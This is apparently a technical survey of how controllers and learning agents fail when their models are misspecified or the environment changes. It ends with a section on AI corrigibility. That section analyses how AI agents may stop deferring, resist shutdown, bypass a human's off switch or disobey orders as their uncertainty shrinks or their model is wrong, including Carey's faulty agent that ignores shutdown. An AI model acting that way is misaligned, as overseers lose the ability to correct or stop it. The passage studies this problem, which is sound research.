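The best-known case of misspecification in control comes from *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983). The controllers in that paper adjust a single set of gains instead of keeping an uncertainty set, but their stability proofs also assume that the true system belongs to a known class.

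In the main simulations, the controller is based on a first-order model, dy/dt = −y + 2u, with input u and output y. The real system also has a fast second-order lag on the input, which the model omits. The controller applies u = k r − K y, where r is the reference signal, and adjusts both gains to make the measured output match that of a reference model. In the first-order model, raising K only speeds up the response, but a fixed K above about 17 makes the real loop unstable.

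One simulation set the reference to zero and added a constant disturbance of 3 to the measured output. The desired output is then zero, so the error e equals the measured output. The adjustment rule raises K at a rate of e², and a larger K makes e smaller but never zero, so K never stops growing. In a rough calculation from these equations, K rises from its initial 0.65 to 17 in about 13 minutes while the error falls from 1.3 to 0.09, so the measured error is smallest just before the controller fails.

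Rohrs and colleagues found the same drift with an oscillating disturbance. The output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation, but K kept growing until the system became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability, and the time it takes grows with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output. With a less damped lag, the system would become unstable once K reached only about 4.4, and a disturbance of 0.1 was enough to cause this.

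A reference signal at 16.1 radians per second drove the system unstable even without a disturbance, while one at 8 radians per second did not. At the higher frequency, the controlled system's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error they should cancel. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

One reply to this conclusion was that the reference signals were at fault. With a constant reference, every pair of gains with k = K + 0.5 gives the correct steady output, so the data cannot determine K, and disturbances can push the gains along that line. A slow oscillation in the reference would determine both gains, but a designer can't always choose the reference. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) note in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that many of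 the early replies relied on such excitation, and that most were qualitative or held only locally.

Other researchers changed the adjustment rule. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains the drift as windup, in which the controller keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove, and describes correction terms that counteract it. The paper describes missing dynamics as a much harder problem than bounded disturbances. With missing dynamics, researchers showed that a controller can keep its solutions bounded by adapting its parameters only within a bounded set.

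Hussain and colleagues proved a result of this kind for any reference signal. Their rule slows outward changes to zero as the gain approaches a fixed limit. The limit must be high enough to control every possible first-order system, and low enough that the loop stays stable with the missing dynamics included. If the designer of Rohrs's system knows only that the model coefficient that equals −1 lies between −1 and 1, their main condition allows a limit on K from about 2 to 13. For the less damped version, the range is only about 2 to 3.7. A limit of 5 would protect the first system but not the second, so the designer still has to know something about the missing dynamics. The theorem guarantees that errors stay bounded, but not that they are small.

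Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, argues that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, and that its failures need to be both explained and remedied. He stresses that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. In Rohrs's system, the first-order model is adequate for slow signals and low gains, but it also appears to permit high gains, where it is badly wrong.

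Recent guarantees still require the unmodeled part of the system to be small. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows an unmodeled term of up to δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖), where Y and U collect recent outputs and inputs, and proves stability if δ is below a threshold. If the model is a neural network, a larger network may reduce δ but can also lower the threshold, so a more accurate model is not always safer.

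### Learning the noise bound

A designer who doubts the noise bound can estimate it from data. Li and colleagues start with the smallest bound under which at least one model fits every observation:

w̄ = min over θ of max over t of ‖x(t+1) − θ z(t)‖∞

where the norm takes the largest component of the error. This estimate can never exceed the true bound, because the true model always fits under the true bound. In the opening example, w̄ is only 0.025 after noise values of 0.95 and 0.9, and the only model that fits under that bound is a = 0.5925. A third noise value of −0.95 raises w̄ to 0.95. With uniform noise up to 0.95 and a constant state, w̄ averages 0.78 after ten observations and 0.93 after 100.

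Using w̄ directly can therefore exclude the true model. Li and colleagues' UCB-SME (upper confidence bound, set-membership estimation) algorithm adds a margin δ(T) that shrinks as observations accumulate, and rebuilds the uncertainty set with w̄ + δ(T) as the bound. For uniform noise and similar distributions, the margin and the set shrink as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. In the Boeing 747 simulation, the corrected bound approached the true one from above, and the sets were smaller than the least-squares regions.

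In return, the designer gives up certainty that the set contains the true model. The set contains it with probability at least 1 − 3ε at any given time, for an ε the designer chooses. This guarantee applies to each time separately, and one for all times together would need a larger margin. The margin also depends on how often the noise comes near its limit, and a designer who doesn't know the limit may not know this either. The algorithm has to process the whole data record each time, and Li and colleagues leave a more efficient version as an open problem.

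UCB-SME also does not guarantee nesting. When the estimated bound rises, models that an earlier set excluded can return, including the true one. This corrects mistakes, but a plan made for the earlier set may not be safe for the returning models. Intersecting the new set with the old one would restore nesting but make any earlier mistake permanent again.

### Margins that never shrink

A simpler defense is to assume a larger bound from the start. If the designer in the example assumes 1.2, the set always contains 0.5, but the overestimate leaves a width of at least 0.025 on either side when the state is 10, or 0.25 when the state is 1. With the original bound of 0.8, the true value was only 0.015 outside the first window. The larger bound therefore adds more width than the error it prevents, but the extra width only reduces performance.

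A constant margin gives little protection against missing dynamics, whose effect usually grows with the state and input. The designer can instead allow for an error of up to 0.8 + δ|x|. If the extra allowance is unnecessary, a half-width of δ still remains around the true model, however strongly the agent excites the system. With δ = 0.02, the agent could never learn a more precisely than ±0.02.

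### Detecting a contradiction and starting over

An empty set proves that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The noise bound may be too small, the equation may lack a term, a sensor may have failed, or the parameter may have changed. An assumption can also be false when the set isn't empty, as in the 34 percent of runs that had a hidden error after ten observations.

The set sometimes shrinks too fast, which is an earlier warning. If the noise were uniform up to 0.8, the set in the example would have an average width of about 0.029 after ten observations. With noise up to 0.95, the average distance from its lower to its upper end is only about 0.005, counting the distance as negative in runs where the ends have crossed. An unusually narrow set can therefore be a sign of misspecification rather than successful learning, but this test requires assuming how the noise is distributed.

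Brändle and colleagues' test of the whole record detects understated noise more clearly, because its set eventually becomes empty if the assumed covariance is too small. With one state, Gaussian noise and a 5 percent failure probability, the set is usually empty after about 1,400 observations if the true standard deviation is 10 percent above the assumed one. The true model fails the test at almost the same time as the best-fitting one, so the set rarely excludes the true model while still containing others. The set can also be empty by chance when the assumptions are correct, so one empty set doesn't prove misspecification. The test also can't detect a disturbance that has exactly the same effect as a different parameter value.

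Once the agent detects a contradiction, it can return to the initial set, but it also has to correct the false assumption, or the same data will produce the same contradiction. In the opening example, the noise values were 0.95, 0.9 and −0.95, so the bound must be at least 0.95. With exactly that bound, the only value that fits is the true one, 0.5, because the noise happened to reach both of its limits. Usually the noise will not have reached both limits, and the smallest bound that fits the data will again leave a wrong model.

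Returning to a wider set may also come too late. In the predictive-control example with inputs of at most 1 and disturbances of at most 0.05, an agent that knows a is at most 1.4 can keep the state bounded from any starting point up to about 2.38. If a can be as high as 1.9, as in the initial set, this works only up to about 1.06. An agent that has moved to a state of 2 because the narrower set allowed it has no guaranteed plan once it goes back to using the initial set. To keep that fallback available, the agent would have to stay within 1.06 throughout, which gives up much of what it gained by learning. The fixed safety check of Aswani and colleagues is limited in a similar way, since it never relies on the learned model for safety.

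### Doubting the whole class of models

Economists have developed a form of caution that remains even when the uncertainty set has shrunk to one model. Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, describe a decision maker who doesn't know which of several structured models is best (ambiguity) and also suspects that all of them are wrong (misspecification). *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains that a decision maker facing ambiguity accepts that the truth lies somewhere in the set, while one concerned about misspecification uses the set without accepting this.

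Hansen and Sargent therefore also evaluate each plan under unstructured alternatives, which need not follow any of the structured models but must be statistically close to one. In a single-round version, the value of a plan is

min over p of [ E_p(payoff) + θ · min over q in Q of D(p‖q) ]

where Q is the set of structured models, p is any alternative distribution and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. Sargent (2019) describes θ as a penalty on a "malevolent alter ego" that distorts the probabilities. A smaller θ makes distortion cheaper and the decision maker more cautious. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) gives an axiomatic foundation for preferences of this kind.

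Suppose a plan yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and θ = 1. If the structured models put the chance of success between 0.6 and 0.95, the plan is worth 0.48 to the cautious agent. If data narrow the chance to exactly 0.9, the plan's value rises to 0.84, while an agent that trusted the model would value it at 0.9. The cautious agent would still prefer a guaranteed 0.87 to the plan, however much data it collected. With θ = 0.2 and the same 0.9 chance of success, the plan would be worth 0.45. The data that narrow Q do not determine θ, so the designer has to decide how much permanent caution is worthwhile.

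This kind of caution does not cover every false assumption, because the divergence is infinite if p gives a positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q. If noise never exceeds 0.8 in any of the structured models, then every alternative in which it can reach 0.95 is infinitely far away, and the minimization excludes it. To guard against a violated noise bound in this way, the designer would have to start with structured models that give larger disturbances some probability.

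## Changing environments and sets that must widen again

The true model can change over time, which researchers call nonstationarity. An agent can then be misled even if its assumptions are correct at every moment. *Online Adversarial Stabilization of Unknown Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Yu, Gupta and Wierman, 2023) gives the example of a power grid, whose layout changes when operators switch lines or when lines fail.

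In the earlier scalar system, with disturbances uniform between −1 and 1 and a state of 10 at every observation, each observation rules out every value of a outside a window of width 0.2. If a rises by 0.001 per step but the agent treats it as constant and intersects all the windows, the set has an even chance of excluding the current value of a after 16 observations, when a has moved by only 0.016. After 200 steps, the set is certain to exclude it. At first the set is usually not empty, so the agent gets no warning. More informative data make the problem worse, because a has to move less to leave a narrower set.

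### How much to remember

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, in which the agent uses only its last W observations. A short window leaves a large sampling error, of order 1/√W for least squares. A long window includes data from when the model was different. If the model drifts by v per step, the oldest data are off by about vW. With constants set to one, the total error is

1/√W + vW.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best window of W = (1/(2v))^(2/3). For v = 0.001 this is about 63 observations, with an error of about 0.19.

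| Window W | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 63 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 250 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |

The agent's conservatism therefore can't fall below about 1.89 v^(1/3), where v is the drift rate. Making the drift a thousand times slower would lower this limit only tenfold. Running the system for longer doesn't help, because the agent has to discard old data as fast as it collects new data. Set membership with a tight noise bound does better because its sampling error is of order 1/W, where W is the window length. The best window is then about 32 observations, and the error is about 0.06.

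The designer has to know v to choose W and to keep containment, because a margin of 1/√W alone covers the sampling error but not the drift. The agent also has to keep collecting informative data. If it holds the state near zero for a whole window, it loses what it knew about a and learns nothing to replace it, so it can't let its probing fade the way learners with a constant model do.

Exponential forgetting is a smoother version of the same idea. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, each observation loses 5 percent of its weight per step, which gives a memory of about 20 observations. Köhler and colleagues use a moving window too, but they intersect its result with the previous set, so the agent never forgets anything.

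### Letting old evidence weaken at a known rate

If the designer knows how fast the model can change, the agent can keep using old data. Suppose an observation places a between 1.2 and 1.4, and a changes by at most 0.05 per step. One step later, a must lie between 1.15 and 1.45. The agent can widen the set by 0.05 on each side and then intersect it with the next window.

Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, built a predictive controller on this rule. Their system has known dynamics and an unknown offset that shifts the state and changes over time. The designer supplies a noise bound, a limit on the offset's change per step and a fixed range that always contains the offset. At every step, the controller loosens the limits that each past observation places on the offset by one step's possible change, but it never loosens the fixed range.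 By induction, the set always contains the offset. If the set contains the offset now, the loosened set contains it at the next step, and the new observation can't exclude it.

In their simulation, each component of the offset lay within ±0.5 and could change by up to 0.05 per step, with noise of up to 0.1. An observation therefore excludes nothing once it is 20 steps old. The set always contained the true offset, and the controller stayed within its limits in all 100 runs. A second version had to stay within the state limits only with a specified probability. It reduced the average cost by 13 percent and broke a limit about 18 percent of the time, below the 40 percent the designer allowed.

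The usual proof of recursive feasibility needs nested sets, and these sets are not nested. Bujarbaruah and colleagues instead compare forecasts for the same future step. Suppose the offset a lies between 1.2 and 1.4 now and can move by 0.05 per step. The planner must then allow for 1.15 to 1.45 one step ahead and 1.1 to 1.5 two steps ahead. If the next observation raises the lower limit of the one-step range to 1.25, the new set runs from 1.25 to 1.45, which extends past the original set's upper limit of 1.4. But the new forecast for the following step is 1.2 to 1.5, which is inside the old forecast of 1.1 to 1.5. The previous plan was safe for the wider forecast, so it is also safe for the narrower one. The terminal set has to work for the whole fixed range, since the offset could be anywhere in that range by the end of the planning horizon.

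Xie, Berberich and Allgöwer (2026), in *Adaptive Data-Driven Min-Max MPC for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, allow the dynamics to change over time. Before the run, they compute a backup feedback that is safe for every model in a fixed prior set. At each step, the controller looks for a better feedback, using recent data and known limits on how much the model can have changed since each observation. The backup satisfies every condition even if the controller ignores all the data, so the problem always has a solution, whether or not the sets are nested. They prove that the state stays within its limits and converges exponentially to zero, or to a region around zero if there is noise.

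This proof needs one feedback for the whole prior set, so learning improves performance but can't extend the range of systems the controller handles.

Older data can be more informative than newer data. In one example, the model repeats every 12 steps and can move by about 0.115 per step within a ball of radius 0.22. Data four steps old cannot rule out any model in the ball, because the model could have crossed the whole ball since then, but data exactly 12 steps old are almost as informative as new data.

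### Stability without a known drift rate

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues requires a noise bound and a fixed set of possible models, but no limit on how fast the true model changes. At each step, it forms the set of models consistent with the latest transition alone. It then selects one model from that set and applies the optimal linear quadratic feedback for that model.

These sets need not lie inside one another, so the nested version of convex body chasing no longer applies. Yu and colleagues use a more general method. For each candidate point, it computes the length of the shortest path that visits every set so far in order and ends at that point, and it uses these lengths to choose the next model. For n parameters, the selected model moves at most about n times as far as the shortest path through the sets, chosen in hindsight. The true model's path also visits every set, so if the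 true model has moved little, the selected model has too.

The resulting guarantee is a bound on the size of the state:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ W c₁ Σ c₂^(Δ(s,t)) ρ^(t−s), summed over past steps s

Here W is the disturbance bound, Δ(s,t) is how far the true model has moved between steps s and t, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ρ is below 1. The effect of an old disturbance fades by a factor of ρ per step, but each unit of model movement multiplies it by c₂. The state stays bounded if the total movement is finite, or if the model drifts steadily by δ per step and ρ c₂^δ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9 and c₂ = 100, for example, that second condition requires δ to be less than 0.023.

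This replaces recursive feasibility with a weaker guarantee. The state remains bounded, but it may exceed the limits the designer chose, and the constants in the proof grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

Yu and colleagues simulated a system that switched at random between two unstable models. They compared their algorithm, which avoids a fixed window, with certainty equivalence using windows of 5, 10 and 20 observations. The longest window failed to stabilize the system in one run, and the shortest failed in another. Their algorithm stabilized the system in both runs without tuning. Two runs are not much evidence for the algorithm, but they show that a designer can't safely pick a window without knowing how the system changes.

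### Detecting a change and starting over

If the model changes rarely but abruptly, the agent can use all its data until it detects a change, then start again from the initial set. This avoids a permanent floor on the error, but detection takes time. Suppose the scalar agent's set has shrunk almost to a point when the true value of a jumps by 0.05. At a state of 10, each new observation has a probability of 0.25 of being inconsistent with the old value, so the agent needs about four observations to detect the change. For a jump of 0.01, it needs about 20. No safety guarantee applies until the agent detects the change, and by the time it resets, it may have no safe plan left, as with a wrong noise bound.

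In reinforcement learning, researchers measure such methods by dynamic regret, which compares the agent with a benchmark that switches to the best policy whenever the environment changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, showed how to turn many algorithms for fixed environments into ones for changing environments. In most cases the result has the best possible order of dynamic regret,

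min{ √(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) },

where L is the number of changes over T steps and Δ is their total size. The agent needs to know neither. With ten changes in a million steps, the first term is about 3,200. Under steady drift of v per step, Δ is vT and the second term becomes v^(1/3) T. The loss per step is then of order v^(1/3), the same cube root as in the sliding-window calculation, and it never goes away.

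The guarantee is less useful in practice than it looks. Gerogiannis (2024) proved in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that the change detector in MASTER, Wei and Luo's algorithm, is not triggered in runs of practical length, so MASTER performs much like an algorithm that restarts at random times. Its regret bound also exceeds the largest possible regret until T is unreasonably large. In simulated bandit problems with abrupt changes, methods built on quickest change detection, which aims to detect changes with minimal delay, consistently did better than MASTER.

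### Widening a set on purpose

In bandit problems, an optimistic agent with a suitable sliding window achieves the best possible order of dynamic regret. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, found that this approach can fail when actions also change the state.

The counterexample has two states with two actions each. At any time, one action in each state keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the other state, and the environment swaps them every 100 steps. The agent estimates its model from a window of 400 steps. By bad luck, it almost always picks the action that currently keeps it in place. In the first state, it tries one action 101 times and moves once, and tries the other 99 times without moving. Averaging these results mixes two environments into a model that matches neither, so the agent concludes that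 leaving the state takes about 100 steps, although one step would have been enough at any time.

Ordinary error margins don't solve this because, for long windows, they shrink until every model in the set makes travel between the states slow. An optimistic agent's regret guarantee gets worse as travel time grows, so a tighter set can give a worse guarantee.

Cheung and colleagues therefore add a constant η to the radius of the set for the transition probabilities. If the widened set contains the current true model, it includes a model with realistic travel times, and the usual argument for optimism works. Otherwise, the environment must have changed by more than η within the window. If the total change over the run is at most B, this can happen only about B/η times, and each occurrence affects at most about W steps. Widening also adds a loss proportional to η at every step, or to ηT over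 T steps, so the designer balances BW/η against ηT.

With known limits on the total change in rewards and transition probabilities, B_r and B_p, dynamic regret is of order

D (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4)

for S states and A actions. D is the longest expected time the agent would need to travel between any two states, if it knew the dynamics and they stayed fixed. With ten states, four actions, a million steps and both limits equal to 1, the recommended window is about 16,000 steps and η is about 0.18. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then about 390,000 times D, so it says little about a run of this length unless D is below 3. If the limits are unknown, a second algorithm divides the run into blocks and uses a bandit method to choose the window and η for each block. Its bound has the same order.

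This widening makes an optimistic agent bolder, whereas it would make a pessimist more cautious.

### Widening after a miss

Unlike the methods so far, adaptive conformal inference makes no assumptions about how the environment changes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method. Its sets contain possible next outcomes instead of models, and their width depends on how often recent sets missed the actual outcome.

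Suppose the target is to miss 20 percent of the time. The agent keeps a working miss rate α(t), which starts at 20 percent, and sets the radius so that this share of past prediction errors would have exceeded it. After each outcome, it updates

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(0.2 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4 percentage points, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 1 point, which allows a narrower set.

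The guarantee holds because the working rate is bounded. If the rate falls to zero or below, the set includes every outcome, so the agent can't miss until the rate is positive again. If it reaches 1, the set is empty and the agent must miss. The working rate therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ, and it can do so only if there are about four hits for every miss. After T steps, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most 17/T, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps, whatever process generates the data.

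This result is about the average, but a safety limit applies at every step. An agent could meet the target by using a set that includes everything at four steps and an empty set at the fifth. More realistically, a robot that spends 80 percent of its time on open floor and 20 percent beside a staircase could meet it by predicting perfectly on the floor and missing at every step near the stairs. The method also widens the set only after a miss, which may already have caused an accident.

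*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the method in a safety filter for robots that learn from camera images. A world model, here a neural network, predicts the next state in a compressed internal description of the scene. A second network, trained inside the world model, scores how safe each state is. When the next image arrives, the filter infers the state from it and measures how far off the prediction was. Adaptive conformal inference converts these errors into a radius. The filter then searches within this radius of the next predicted state for the lowest safety score. If that score is below a threshold, a backup policy takes over. The radius starts at a cap that Cao and Bansal choose from earlier trajectories, and it shrinks if the predictions are accurate.

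In one simulation, a car entered a slippery region that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. Cao and Bansal's filter intervened in time. A competing filter, which measured disagreement among several networks, did not react because the networks all made similar wrong predictions, and the car crashed. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When they disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, one competitor failed less often, but it frequently stalled and left the task unfinished.

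They also made 480 hardware runs, in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. With delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. These runs replayed recorded movements, so they are weaker evidence about how the filter would perform with a robot that reacts to its interventions.

Cao and Bansal state that the filter gives no formal safety guarantee. Capping the radius weakens the coverage result. With the hardware settings, their theorem guarantees with 75 percent probability that the miss rate is at most 45 percent plus 17/T. The theorem assumes that new trajectories statistically resemble the earlier ones, which may be false when the filter intervenes. Even when the set contains the true next state, the safety score may be wrong, because the network that computes it learned from the same faulty world model.

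### Ambiguity that data do not remove

Past data give no information about how some quantities will change. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) describe an urn with five balls, each black or white. A coin toss permanently sets the color of one ball. Before every draw, a new administrator who knows nothing of the past replaces the other four and must include at least one of each color. An agent that sees many draws can learn the color of the fixed ball, but it has no reason to think that earlier administrators' choices will help it predict the next one's.

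Before any draws, the chance of drawing black is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent becomes certain that the fixed ball is black, the range becomes 0.4 to 0.8, which is just as wide. If the other four balls were also fixed, the range would shrink to a single number.

Epstein and Schneider represent the learnable part by a parameter with a set of priors, and the rest by a set of likelihoods, which are rules for how the parameter produces data. The agent considers every combination of prior and past likelihoods, and drops those that explain the data much worse than the best one. It repeats this test after every draw, so a dropped combination can return, and a surprising draw can widen the range of beliefs about the fixed ball. In the long run, under conditions that let the data identify the parameter, the agent becomes certain of the parameter but still considers every likelihood possible for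 the next draw. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* allows ambiguity to remain even with one unchanging urn, because experiments had found that people's choices did not become consistent with a single probability as they learned.

In Epstein and Schneider's model, the modeler, not the agent, decides in advance which features the agent can learn, much as an engineer decides whether to treat a quantity as a fixed parameter or as a disturbance.

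They apply the model to an investor who learns about stock returns. The average monthly return is the sum of a fixed part and a part that varies unpredictably within ±λ. After t months, the range of expected returns that the investor considers possible extends

λ + bσ/√t

on either side of the observed average. Here σ is the monthly volatility, about 5.5 percent in their US data, and b depends on how readily the investor drops explanations that fit badly. With b = 2, the second term is 1 percentage point after ten years and half a point after 40, while λ stays the same. As the second term shrinks, the investor puts more money into stocks even if the average return has not changed.

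## AI agents whose caution rests on what they do not yet know

Like Epstein and Schneider's investor, an AI agent can become less cautious just by learning more. This is a concern for some proposals to keep AI agents under human control, in which the agent asks permission, waits or lets people switch it off because it doesn't know exactly what they want. Its uncertainty set contains the preferences those people might have, and as that set shrinks, the agent may lose its reason to defer to them.

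### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, which may be negative. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its goal is to get the human as much value as possible. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

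A human who never makes mistakes allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting prevents every harmful action. If the robot expects U to be positive, waiting improves on acting at once by

E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0).

This is the value of the information in the human's decision, and it is never negative. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Waiting then gains 0.198. If the robot learns more and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the gain is only 0.002.

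But people make mistakes, so the table also shows what happens if the human makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, however much is at stake.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting, perfect human | Gain from waiting, human wrong 5 percent of the time | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.198 | 0.153 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.042 | 0.012 | 7% |
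| 0.25 | 2% | 0.002 | −0.023 | 0.4% |

In the last row the robot acts without waiting, although the human is as reliable as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the pattern is the same. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² falls to zero, the first term disappears. A robot that is certain of U therefore gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and it loses value if the human makes mistakes. Acting without waiting is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the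 toddler an off switch.

The result does not depend on the normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that five summary statistics determine the robot's choice.

Designers could try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the robot's value, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, so this approach would probably lose more value as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

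### Obedience that falls with experience

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given from the start. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers the human's preferences from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if it differs from the latest order. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best action. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned.

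A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about also becomes disobedient, but for a bad reason. Suppose a cleaning robot considers only speed and energy use. One of its programs is fast and efficient, another is slow and wasteful, and a third is in between on both. The human orders the third because it is the quietest. No weighting of speed and energy use makes the third program the best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and never follows it.

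In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still learned the right preferences. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

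Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it seen no others. A robot with the right features and a maximum-likelihood estimate would nearly always have done so. If the robot often would have disobeyed, it keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did not reduce long-run performance when none were, but it does not detect every kind of error.

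### The problem of fully updated deference

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. In their example, an agent aims to maximize people's internal satisfaction but doesn't yet know what satisfies them. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist a shutdown meant to stop it from drugging people.

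Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper, later called this the problem of fully updated deference. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and quotes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-authored the off-switch game paper.

The objection assumes that the agent defers only because people's reactions contain information about its goal. The off-switch game is designed to make this true. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

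The next premise is that the agent can get the same information without giving up control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the first row of the table, waiting for the human who errs 5 percent of the time is worth 0.653 in total. If the robot could discover U by itself at a loss of c in utility, doing so would be worth 0.698 − c, so it would bypass the human whenever c was below 0.045.

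The agent must also stop learning at some point, though it doesn't have to be certain by then. Yudkowsky points out that the agent stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find any that would justify the search, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities.

The objection also assumes that this average can be far from what people want. Designers have to specify a rule for how the agent infers preferences from behavior, but people are inconsistent, change their minds and are sometimes wrong about what they want. If the rule is imperfect, the agent can end up with the wrong goal however much evidence it collects.

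Finally, the agent can foresee all this and resist shutdown before it has finished learning. The essay describes an agent that wrongly believes people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose it considers both equally likely and making the right item is worth 1, so a guess is worth 0.5. If it expects people to achieve 0.6 by its own standard after switching it off, shutdown is better than guessing. But it could also stay on, find out which item is right and then make it, which is worth 1 minus the value lost in finding out. The agent resists shutdown if that loss is below 0.4.

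If all the premises hold, uncertainty delays the agent's pursuit of a wrong goal but does not make the agent accept correction of that goal.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming mistake can produce this outcome. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a sign error makes the agent use 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both above 1, so it takes that action whatever the human orders.

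The faulty agent is uncertain about θ, but no value of θ would make it obey. It treats the human's objection as one of the occasional mistakes it expects people to make. In 5 percent of cases it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. This is more than 2, the most the human could gain in any other case. Offering a shutdown instruction does not help, because the agent ignores that too.

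### When fading deference is the right result

Russell replied that the objection assumes an agent that is sure of something badly wrong. An agent that starts with a broad prior and updates it gradually should never reach that state. While it is uncertain, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Once it has learned what people want, it has less reason to defer, but it also makes fewer mistakes that they would need to correct. Russell added that if the agent's final goal differs from people's true preferences by 0.1 percent, they would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

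This reply holds only if something like containment does, meaning that the prior includes people's preferences or something very close to them. Carey's faulty agent and the robots with missing features do not meet this condition, so more data can shrink their uncertainty sets around a wrong model.

The 0.1 percent bound also has to hold for every outcome the agent could bring about. If two goals never differ by more than 0.1 percent of the full range of value, pursuing the wrong one loses at most 0.2 percent. The loss has no such limit if the goals are that close only on familiar outcomes, because the agent looks for the outcome with the highest score, which may be an unfamiliar one on which the goals differ completely.

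People's behavior may not contain enough information to show what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes actions that are optimal under more than one goal. Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to want tea specifically or to accept any hot drink, and that someone who would accept any hot drink picks tea half the time. If the person picks tea, the probability that they want tea specifically rises only to two thirds, even if they never make mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a more general problem, which is that an agent can't infer both what people want and how rationally they pursue it from their behavior without assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

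The off switch would still be useful even if the robot knew people's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a human may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, and so may recognize that a plan the robot favors would be disastrous. Problems can also arise when the robot knows something the human doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the game to private information and found that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown.

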